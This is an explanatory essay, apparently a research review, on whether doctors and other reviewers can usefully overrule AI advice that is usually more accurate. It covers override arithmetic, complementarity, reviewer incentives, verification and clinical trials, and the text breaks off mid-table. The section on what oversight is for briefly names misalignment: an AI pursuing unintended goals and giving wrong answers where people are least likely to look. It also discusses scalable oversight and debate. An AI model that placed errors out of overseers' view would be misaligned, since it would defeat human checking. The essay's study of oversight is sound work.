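# Can human judgment stay meaningful when AI advice is usually better?

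## The question and the ideas it needs

Many AI tools give advice to a person, who then makes the decision. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of her patients correctly and consults an AI tool that is right for 90% of them. When their diagnoses differ, she has to choose. Always following the tool would raise her accuracy from 80% to 90%, but her own opinion would then make no difference to any patient. To do better than 90%, she has to overrule the tool in the right cases, and all she knows for certain in each case is that the tool is usually more accurate than she is.

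In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in an online psychology magazine, imagines two hospitals using the same tool, DocBot. AutoMedica carries out DocBot's treatment plans automatically, while at BetterTogether doctors review each plan and may change it. Many patients would feel safer at BetterTogether, but it is less clear that they would be safer, since a reviewer who is wrong more often than DocBot can spoil good plans as well as correct bad ones. The general question is what a person's judgment is still worth, and for what purpose, once the AI is right more often than the person.

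### Designs that keep the user judging

A judgment-preserving design is a way of building an AI tool so that users still form and use their own judgment. Designers took up the idea because people often accept a recommendation without much thought, even when it is wrong.

One remedy is to ask for the user's answer before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a simple version with photographs of meals. Users had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation only after choosing, and could then change their answer. The order matters because people tend to anchor on the first answer they see. The same team also tried two milder versions, one that hid the suggestion behind a button and one that made the user wait 30 seconds for it. All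 three are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea back to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

A tool can also show evidence without recommending a decision. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never recommends an answer. Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence and calls the approach evaluative AI. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example for skin cancer, in which the user looks at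 an image and sees the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

Miller stipulates that both friends have shown excellent judgement but doesn't say how it compares with yours. That comparison matters because if Prudence would have been right nine times in ten and you are right eight times in ten, Prudence's tact leads to one more mistake in every ten decisions. Miller does limit the proposal to infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options.

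The third common design, used at BetterTogether, is the final veto, in which the AI makes a proposal and a person can stop or replace it. A veto is easy to add to an existing system, and a user who is content to approve everything has to do very little. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators want the reviewer to have both the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Organisations can grant that authority more easily than they can supply the knowledge.

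All these designs assume that the user's judgment adds something the AI's answer lacks, and sometimes it plainly does. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists possible sources of this addition, including different information, objectives and models of the world. The standard example is the "broken leg", which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg yesterday can confidently overrule the formula, however good its record. Our doctor may have watched a patient limp in from the car park, which the tool's data didn't include.

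But the assumption can fail without anybody noticing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may go wrong together because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If a doctor learned from the same textbooks the tool was trained on, her opinion may add little to what the tool already had, even though she reached it herself.

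### Measuring what people and AI do together

Suppose the doctor reaches 85% with the tool, up from 80% on her own. This is augmentation, which means that a person performs better with AI than without it. But the hospital would have got more diagnoses right by using the tool's answers unchanged, a baseline known as AI alone. If she and the tool had reached 93% together, they would have achieved complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human-AI synergy", as do other writers. A claim that a tool "helps doctors" usually refers to augmentation, so it can be true even if the doctors make the tool's results worse.

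Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)},

where L measures the errors that each makes over the same set of cases. They draw attention to some awkward properties of the definition. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a bad AI can satisfy it by being less bad together. It ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it took. And nobody can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, which means it describes past cases and gives the doctor no instruction about the patient in front of her.

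The score of the pair depends on what happens when person and AI disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision are each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In four of them either the doctor or the tool starts out right and the other wrong:

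| Doctor's own answer | Tool's answer | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | a correct override |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | the advice corrected the doctor |

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when the doctor correctly suspects pneumonia but changes her diagnosis to bronchitis because the tool gives that answer. She also over-relies if she had no better answer of her own, though in that case the advice didn't make her diagnosis worse. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when she stays with bronchitis after the tool correctly gives pneumonia. An override is any case in which the person replaces the AI's answer with their own, whether or not theirs is better.

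Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. People often use the term to mean over-reliance in general, but it is better kept for this one cause. The World Economic Forum article describes a radiologist whose AI flags anomalies very accurately and who, after the hundredth scan, has drifted from evaluating the image to confirming the AI's reading. The habit forms because it does no harm on most scans. Under-reliance is usually blamed on algorithm aversion, a readiness to dismiss advice from a machine that one would have accepted from a colleague. A design that reduces one of these tendencies can easily strengthen the other. Making people more sceptical of advice protects them from the tool's mistakes but exposes them to more of their own, and when the tool is right nine times in ten, they have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept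 bad advice.

### Three ways of being outperformed

"The AI is usually better" covers situations that differ a great deal for the person involved. In the mildest, the AI is better on average but makes mistakes on different cases than the person does. Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients, and the doctor is wrong about 20 and the tool about 10. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect about 8 patients for whom only the doctor is right, 18 for whom only the tool is right, and 2 for whom both are wrong. The doctor can improve on the tool's diagnosis only for those 8. Whether her overrides help depends on how many of them are among the 8 and how many are among the 18.

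The same two accuracy figures also allow a much worse case for her, in which the tool's 10 errors all fall on patients she would also have got wrong. Then the tool is right and she is wrong on 10 patients, and the reverse never happens, so every override is a mistake. Her second opinion cannot serve as a check on the tool, even though the tool is still wrong about one patient in ten. Real cases will seldom be this clear-cut. If the tool is better on nearly every case, an occasional broken leg remains, and she has to find it among many more disagreements in which she is wrong.

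Average accuracy does not show which of these situations a doctor is in. Campagner and colleagues describe a stronger condition, also from Meehl, under which the algorithm is better than the person both at detecting a disease when it is present and at ruling it out when it is absent. Broken-leg cases can still exist under that condition, so it does not show which situation the doctor is in either.

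In the remaining situation, the user can no longer tell whether an answer is right. This is a different kind of shortfall, because producing an answer and checking one are separate abilities. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it at once when the tool names it and points to the blood result that suggests it. As long as checking is easier than producing, a person can be far worse than the AI at a task and still judge its work. Judging becomes difficult with tasks that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

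An extreme case came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the best-known open problem in the subject. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came without a version for human readers. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result a day later, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes mathematicians scrambling to work out how the proof goes. They know the theorem is true because a program they trust accepted the code. People still had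 to check that the formal statement, a small part of the code, matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so a person who cannot follow an AI's answer has little to go on except the AI's record.

Research on scalable oversight tries to address this problem by developing methods for people, often with help from AI, to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim more abstractly as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which argued better. A doctor who could not evaluate a long genetic analysis from scratch might be able to judge a dispute about one step of it, if the opposing AI had an incentive to point out the faulty step.

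How far ahead the AI is varies by task, even within one job. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers described in *Science* a diagnostic tool that chooses questions and tests as results come in. On more than 300 highly unusual and confusing cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). That ratio may not hold for common problems like ear infections, but it is a much wider gap than 90 to 80. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argued in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors are still better at deciding what to do once the diagnosis is known. A doctor may therefore have little to add to the AI's diagnosis but a good deal to add when choosing the patient's treatment.

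### What the judgment is for

So far the measure has been accuracy, as it is in most experiments on AI advice. On this view, the doctor's judgment is meaningful if it helps more patients get the right diagnosis. If AI did better without her, that would be reason enough for her to step aside.

Safety is a different reason to keep the doctor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One such risk is a fault. For example, a software update might make DocBot overlook a dangerous drug interaction in patients over eighty while barely changing its overall accuracy. Another is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and may give wrong answers where people are least likely to look. A 90% record reflects the conditions under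 which it was measured, so it is weak evidence about either danger. Someone who cares about safety could reasonably accept slightly lower everyday accuracy in return for a person who would catch such a failure. But if the doctor lowers accuracy by two percentage points and would also have missed the drug interaction, keeping her is a bad policy.

The last aim is the person's agency. Miller objects to recommendations partly because they take control away from decision-makers, an objection that would hold even if every recommendation were correct. Ferrario and colleagues note that in much of the work on AI-assisted decisions, the human stays accountable for the outcome. It is uncomfortable to answer for a treatment plan that one neither formed nor understood, and a patient who asks why she is taking a drug may want to hear it from someone who knows the reason. Agency is also the easiest of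 the aims to fake. In-Mind warns that a doctor's signature may lead patients to believe the doctor can explain or change DocBot's plan when she can do neither.

A design can serve one of these aims and damage another. Asking the doctor for her diagnosis first keeps her thinking, but it may also make her cling to a wrong answer she has just written down. Letting DocBot handle routine cases alone could raise accuracy, but she would lose the daily contact with its output that would help her notice when it starts to fail.

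## Theory: when a less accurate person can still improve on the AI

A reviewer who is right less often than the AI can still improve its results if she overrides it rarely, in cases where she is more likely than the AI to be right.

### The override arithmetic

If an AI answers 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly, it makes 50 errors, and a reviewer who corrects 40% of them gains 20 correct answers. But each time she overrides a correct answer, she makes it wrong, so she improves on the AI only if she overrides fewer than 20 of the 950 correct answers, or under 2.1%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99% and she still corrects 40% of its errors, she fixes only 4 of 10. She must then override fewer than 4 of the 990 correct answers, or under about 0.4%, which is about a fifth of the earlier limit.

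Write p for the AI's error rate, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w for the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Her overrides help when

c × p > w × (1 − p), or equivalently c / w > (1 − p) / p.

The fraction on the far right is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 19 to 1 at 95% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. To improve on the AI, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one, or more than 99 times as likely with the better AI. The same odds apply to a single patient. A doctor whose tool is right 99% of the time should overrule it only on evidence that is more than 99 times as likely to appear when the tool is wrong as when it is right. A feeling that pneumonia fits a little better than bronchitis is much weaker evidence than that, though a broken leg may be strong enough. With more than two possible answers,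 the test is harder to pass, because she may notice an error and replace it with a different one.

A less accurate person can meet this condition because it doesn't depend on how accurate the reviewer is when working alone. That accuracy does matter if she overrides the AI whenever she prefers her own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of an advised person, assuming that her errors and the AI's are unrelated. Under that assumption, if the doctor who is right 80% of the time sees 1,000 patients with a tool that is right 90% of the time, only she is right for 80 patients and only the tool is right for 180. If she keeps her own diagnosis for 60 of the 80, she can keep it for at most 59 of the 180 and still improve on the tool. With a tool that is 99% accurate, only she is right for 8 patients and only the tool is right for 198. If she keeps her diagnosis for 6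 of the 8, she can keep it for at most 5 of the 198.

People can miss this standard by a wide margin. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants whose lie detector was 90% accurate were right 76% of the time. People are more likely to meet the standard when they know which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers override it only there.

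### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the two quantities that limit what any combination of person and AI can gain. The opportunity is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk is the share where the reverse is true. Routing means choosing which of the two answers to use in each case. A perfect router, which Shi and colleagues call an oracle, picks a correct answer whenever the person or the AI has one.

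A perfect router's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. It also equals the person's accuracy plus the risk, since both sums include every case that the person, the AI or both got right. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is therefore the smaller of opportunity and risk. If the doctor and the 90% tool make unrelated errors, the opportunity is 8% and the risk is 18%, so a perfect router would reach 98%, 8 points more than the tool alone.

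When the AI is more accurate than the person, the opportunity (the share of cases where only the person is right) is always smaller than the risk (the share where only the AI is right). The opportunity also cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so if the AI is 99% accurate, even an ideal partner can add at most one percentage point. There is far more room for improvement when both make many mistakes. On a set of safety-related tasks where people and AI were each right somewhat under two thirds of the time, Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%.

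A real router can't always pick the right answer, so the opportunity is an upper limit on the improvement. Helping the person can also shrink the opportunity. Suppose the doctor starts out right about 80% of patients, whether the tool gets them right or wrong. She then begins studying the tool's reasoning before answering, and is now right about 95% of the patients the tool gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 89.5%, but the opportunity has fallen from 8% to 4% because she now makes more of the same mistakes as the tool. This is an argument for asking for the doctor's answer before she sees the tool's reasoning, even if she would score higher after seeing it. But this only helps if somebody can then tell when to use her answer.

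### When both have seen the same evidence

People who combine their own judgment with the AI's have to consider what evidence each is based on. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

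But suppose the AI flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray that worried the doctor. In the extreme case, the second flag adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will wrongly believe the patient is very probably ill. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and in the model it determines when a person is worth keeping in the decision.

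The model concerns estimates of a number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital. There is a large pool of small, noisy clues. The person averages the clues she has, and the AI does the same with its own. Precision, the inverse of the variance, measures how informative each average is, and it grows with the number of clues. Write τ_H for the person's precision, τ_A for the AI's, and τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then

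- person alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A)
- person using the AI with correlation neglect: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The λ term is the loss from the overlap. Part of it arises because shared clues add no new information, and the rest because the person counts them twice.

Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds for the AI. It is good enough to help when the person does better with it than without it, which requires

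τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. The AI is good enough to replace her when it does better alone than she does with it. As long as the overlap leaves any useful range for the pair, that happens above

τ_A = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ.

Setting τ_0 and τ_H to 1 expresses the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's:

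| Overlap | Person with AI beats person alone from | AI alone is best from |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | any precision | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 85% | no useful range | 1.00 |

Complementarity exists only between the two thresholds, and shared information narrows that range. The lower threshold rises because a weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows tells her little that is new and makes her overconfident in evidence she already had. The upper threshold falls because she adds little to a strong AI and distorts what it contributes. With these values, the range disappears once the overlap exceeds 75%.

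The replacement threshold exists only because the person combines the evidence badly. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap could always benefit from her own clues, so replacing her would never improve accuracy. Amin and colleagues conclude that replacement becomes unavoidable if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it. They also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as it uses the same kinds of data. New sensors can increase the overlap. If a hospital put a camera in the car park, for example, the tool could also detect the patient's limp, one of the few clues that only the doctor had before.

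The practical advice is to train AI on what people miss. Alex Moehring, an economist who has studied radiologists, similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can be a better partner if it relies on separate information. The radiologists he studied double-counted information they shared with the AI, but they also gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. The person in the model never makes this second mistake because she knows exactly how precise she and the AI are. The thresholds are therefore better evidence of the direction of overlap's effect than of when a real doctor should step aside. Amin and colleagues also don't measure the overlap in any actual field.

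### Paying someone to look for rare errors

The reviewer also needs a reason to look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School showed in 2025 that getting reviewers to do so becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it for managers. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate and extend the mathematics in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

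Suppose a careful check always catches an error but takes effort the reviewer values at $1. Her employer cannot see whether she checked, so it pays her a fixed sum for each correct result. If she passes on the AI's answer unchecked, she loses that sum only when the AI is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the sum has to reach $20 before checking is worth the effort. It has to reach $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer also pays this sum in nearly every case, since nearly every result is correct whether or not she checked.

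Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Random spot checks don't help if the pay still depends only on whether the results are correct. The cost of more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a high overall score, may grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit as errors become rarer.

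Some of this cost would remain even if every reviewer were perfectly conscientious. At a dollar a check, finding one error costs an average of $20 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The incentive problem adds to this cost. According to Wharton's summary, a rational manager might respond by accepting the AI's occasional failures, delaying the better AI, or even choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. In an earlier framework, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues raised the related danger that people who rely on AI put in less effort.

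Getting a reviewer to check the AI's work costs much less when its errors are predictable. Suppose its 10 errors in 1,000 cases all fall among 50 cases of a type the reviewer can recognise. The error rate in that group is 20%, so a payment of $5 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The override test is also easier to pass there, because the odds that the AI is right are only 4 to 1. Cachon therefore puts great value on knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in.

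Yin and colleagues propose another solution, in which the employer deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer in a small, random share of cases and pays her a bonus for each one she corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even when the AI's own errors are rare. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer will learn to recognize them and check everything else less carefully.

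In Yin and colleagues' model, effort can correct errors but never spoils a correct answer, so the model leaves out the losses from overriding correct answers. Planting errors could increase those losses. If the AI is 99% accurate and the employer plants errors in 5% of cases, about 6% of the answers the reviewer sees are wrong. Evidence of 16 to 1 against an answer would then justify an override, while overriding a genuine AI answer requires 99 to 1. A reviewer who adjusts sensibly to the higher error rate will override the real AI too often, unless she also loses money for spoiling correct answers.

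### Checking an answer and producing one

Whether anyone can reach odds of 99 to 1 depends largely on how hard the answer is to check. Much of the hope for supervising stronger AI rests on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and in some cases it is far easier.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture held that if a certain determinant calculated from the map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. The counterexample is a map given by three formulas. Anyone who knows calculus can work out that its determinant is −2. Substituting three particular points then shows that the map sends all three to the same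 point, so nothing can undo it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, calls this an extremely quick verification but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formulas. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated the day of the announcement.

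Checking a proposal can be harder than making it. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits people in general would take years. He adds that some tasks fall in between, since checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A lot of medical advice resembles the diet. A doctor can check within minutes that a prescription is within the safe dose, but may never find out whether the drug was the best choice for this patient.

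*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing an answer can also be easier than checking one when a question has many correct answers. Suppose someone asks for two networks that differ in more than their labels. A person can answer with an easy example, such as one network with three links and another with four. Checking can be much harder because the checker doesn't choose the example, and may have to decide whether two large networks with equal numbers of links are the same apart from their labels.

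How hard it is to check software depends on what is being checked. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that people struggle to find subtle bugs in a large program but can much more easily confirm a bug that someone else points out. That supports using one AI to criticise another's work. Confirming that a program has no bugs is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out a fault anywhere in it. A program can also pass every test without doing what its user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* argues that, for AI systems that write code, checking the code has become harder than writing it, since any automatic check is only a stand-in for what people intended.

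Fok and Weld apply the same idea to AI explanations, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the path crosses a wall. Without the path, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. Now suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me". The highlight shows what influenced the AI, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To find out, the user has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

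Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments fits the argument. Of 29 comparisons, five used explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and it was unclear whether the explanations were the reason. Fok and Weld classified these published studies themselves, so the match is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance would have been. Verification also has limits that no explanation removes. A bad path through the maze doesn't prove that there is no good one, and evidence about a prisoner today can't settle whether he will offend again.

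But a person who can reliably check the AI's answers can help even if she is far worse than the AI at solving the problems. Suppose she can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, but can solve only 30% of the problems it gets wrong. If the AI is 95% accurate, the two together reach 96.5%. She never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so she passes the override test however good the AI becomes.

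Fok and Weld think a person who can't check the AI's answer should usually defer to it. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of her answer, and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though following it was clearly the best policy.

### What the models leave out

The override arithmetic counts all errors equally. If correcting one of the AI's errors is worth ten times as much as avoiding a wrong override, the reviewer of the 99% AI can spoil almost 4% of its correct answers, instead of 0.4%, before doing more harm than good. Such a difference is realistic in screening, where a missed cancer may lead to a death and a false alarm to a second scan. A wrong override can also be the more harmful error, if it sends a healthy patient to surgery.

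The arithmetic also assumed that the reviewer keeps correcting 40% of the errors as the AI improves. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models how much effort people choose to make. In its model, effort falls as the AI gets better and stops once the AI's capability passes a certain level. If our reviewer's correction rate fell from 40% to 10%, she would fix one error in 1,000 cases, and a single wrong override would cancel that gain. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses how workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI's capability affect their effort, and so whether a better AI produces better joint results.

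People's skill also changes. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), a more reliable AI leaves people with fewer failures to learn from. The Bayesian model covers a single decision, so it leaves out how a person might lose skill or learn how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's.

All of these models also treat the AI's errors as accidents that occur at a known rate. Errors from a faulty software update or a misaligned AI don't fit that assumption. A hospital that knows how often a reviewer corrects ordinary mistakes would still know very little about how many of these errors she would find.

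## Pooled experiments and clinical trials: people with AI against AI alone

Experiments can show whether people override AI well enough to improve on it. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people and the AI did separately and together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

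### The size of the loss

The experiments contained 370 comparisons, on tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. The researchers pooled them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pooled result of g = −0.23 would mean that a person and an AI together scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The pair outperformed people alone by g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement by the usual conventions.

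The loss depended heavily on who was better alone, and also on the kind of task:

| Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

When the AI was better alone, its advice still raised people's scores by 0.74. They ended up 0.54 below the AI, so the advice seems to have closed a little more than half of the gap. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though results were significantly better on these tasks than on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that a person creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer, and the person then made the final choice.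 Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

In one of the pooled experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people with AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, although the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants.

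Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But much of the same pattern could appear if people simply stuck to their own answers too often, since this does little harm when they are usually right but a lot when the AI is. People judging the hotel reviews also had few good opportunities to override the AI. If half the reviews were fake, guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so many of the cases where only the person was right were probably lucky guesses, which people can't learn to recognise.

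### Newer models and different people

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Fewer than one in ten comparisons included a score for AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The confidence interval overlaps the earlier one, so it is unclear whether the loss has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but an AI agent built on another company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

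These averages are a poor guide to how a specialist would do with a current model. The 2024 analysis stops in mid-2023, and *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that developers have since replaced. If AI is now better than people at more tasks, the loss of 0.54 is more relevant than the overall average. But that figure combines cases where the AI was slightly better than people with cases where it was far better, so it doesn't show how the loss changes as the AI's lead grows.

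The participants ranged from doctors to students and crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. In the newer data, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other people did. A specialist may know where a tool tends to fail, like the photographer in the snow, or have evidence the tool lacks, but she may also be more likely to overrule good advice. About 98% of the variation in the 2024 results came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average predicts poorly what would happen in any particular hospital.

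### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to discover when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalyzes all 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In the typical study, a participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies showed participants the correct answer after each case.

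With feedback, a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.12, and without feedback they fell short by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Those pairs came out 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer look sounder, and people need feedback to learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

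The evidence for this is thin. The gain of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons and could be zero. No study varied only the feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that do this.

Feedback can also help people without producing complementarity. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. That moves their accuracy towards the AI's. To exceed the AI's accuracy, they would have to learn which of its answers to reject, but someone who sees 30 cases from an AI that is right 99% of the time has about a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. Doctors may also learn the right answer only months later, or not at all.

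### Doctors with diagnostic AI

Much of the later medical research starts from a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran at the end of 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

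Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer from GPT-4 that would have scored 92%, so the result doesn't show that they ignored excellent advice. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone in advance, while the doctors wrote their own questions, and a fifth of those with access had never used such a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up with a trial of a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration that compared having the doctor go first with having the AI go first.

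A second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, had a different result. In it, 92 doctors described how they would manage a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, using GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. The trial is the best counterexample to the idea that adding a doctor always makes a better AI perform worse. Still, the doctors on average did not improve on GPT-4, even though it earned less than half of the available points.

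*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists both trials and a third, in which a specialised Google model helped 20 doctors with difficult published cases. The table below adds the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The four scores measure different things, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

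| Task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
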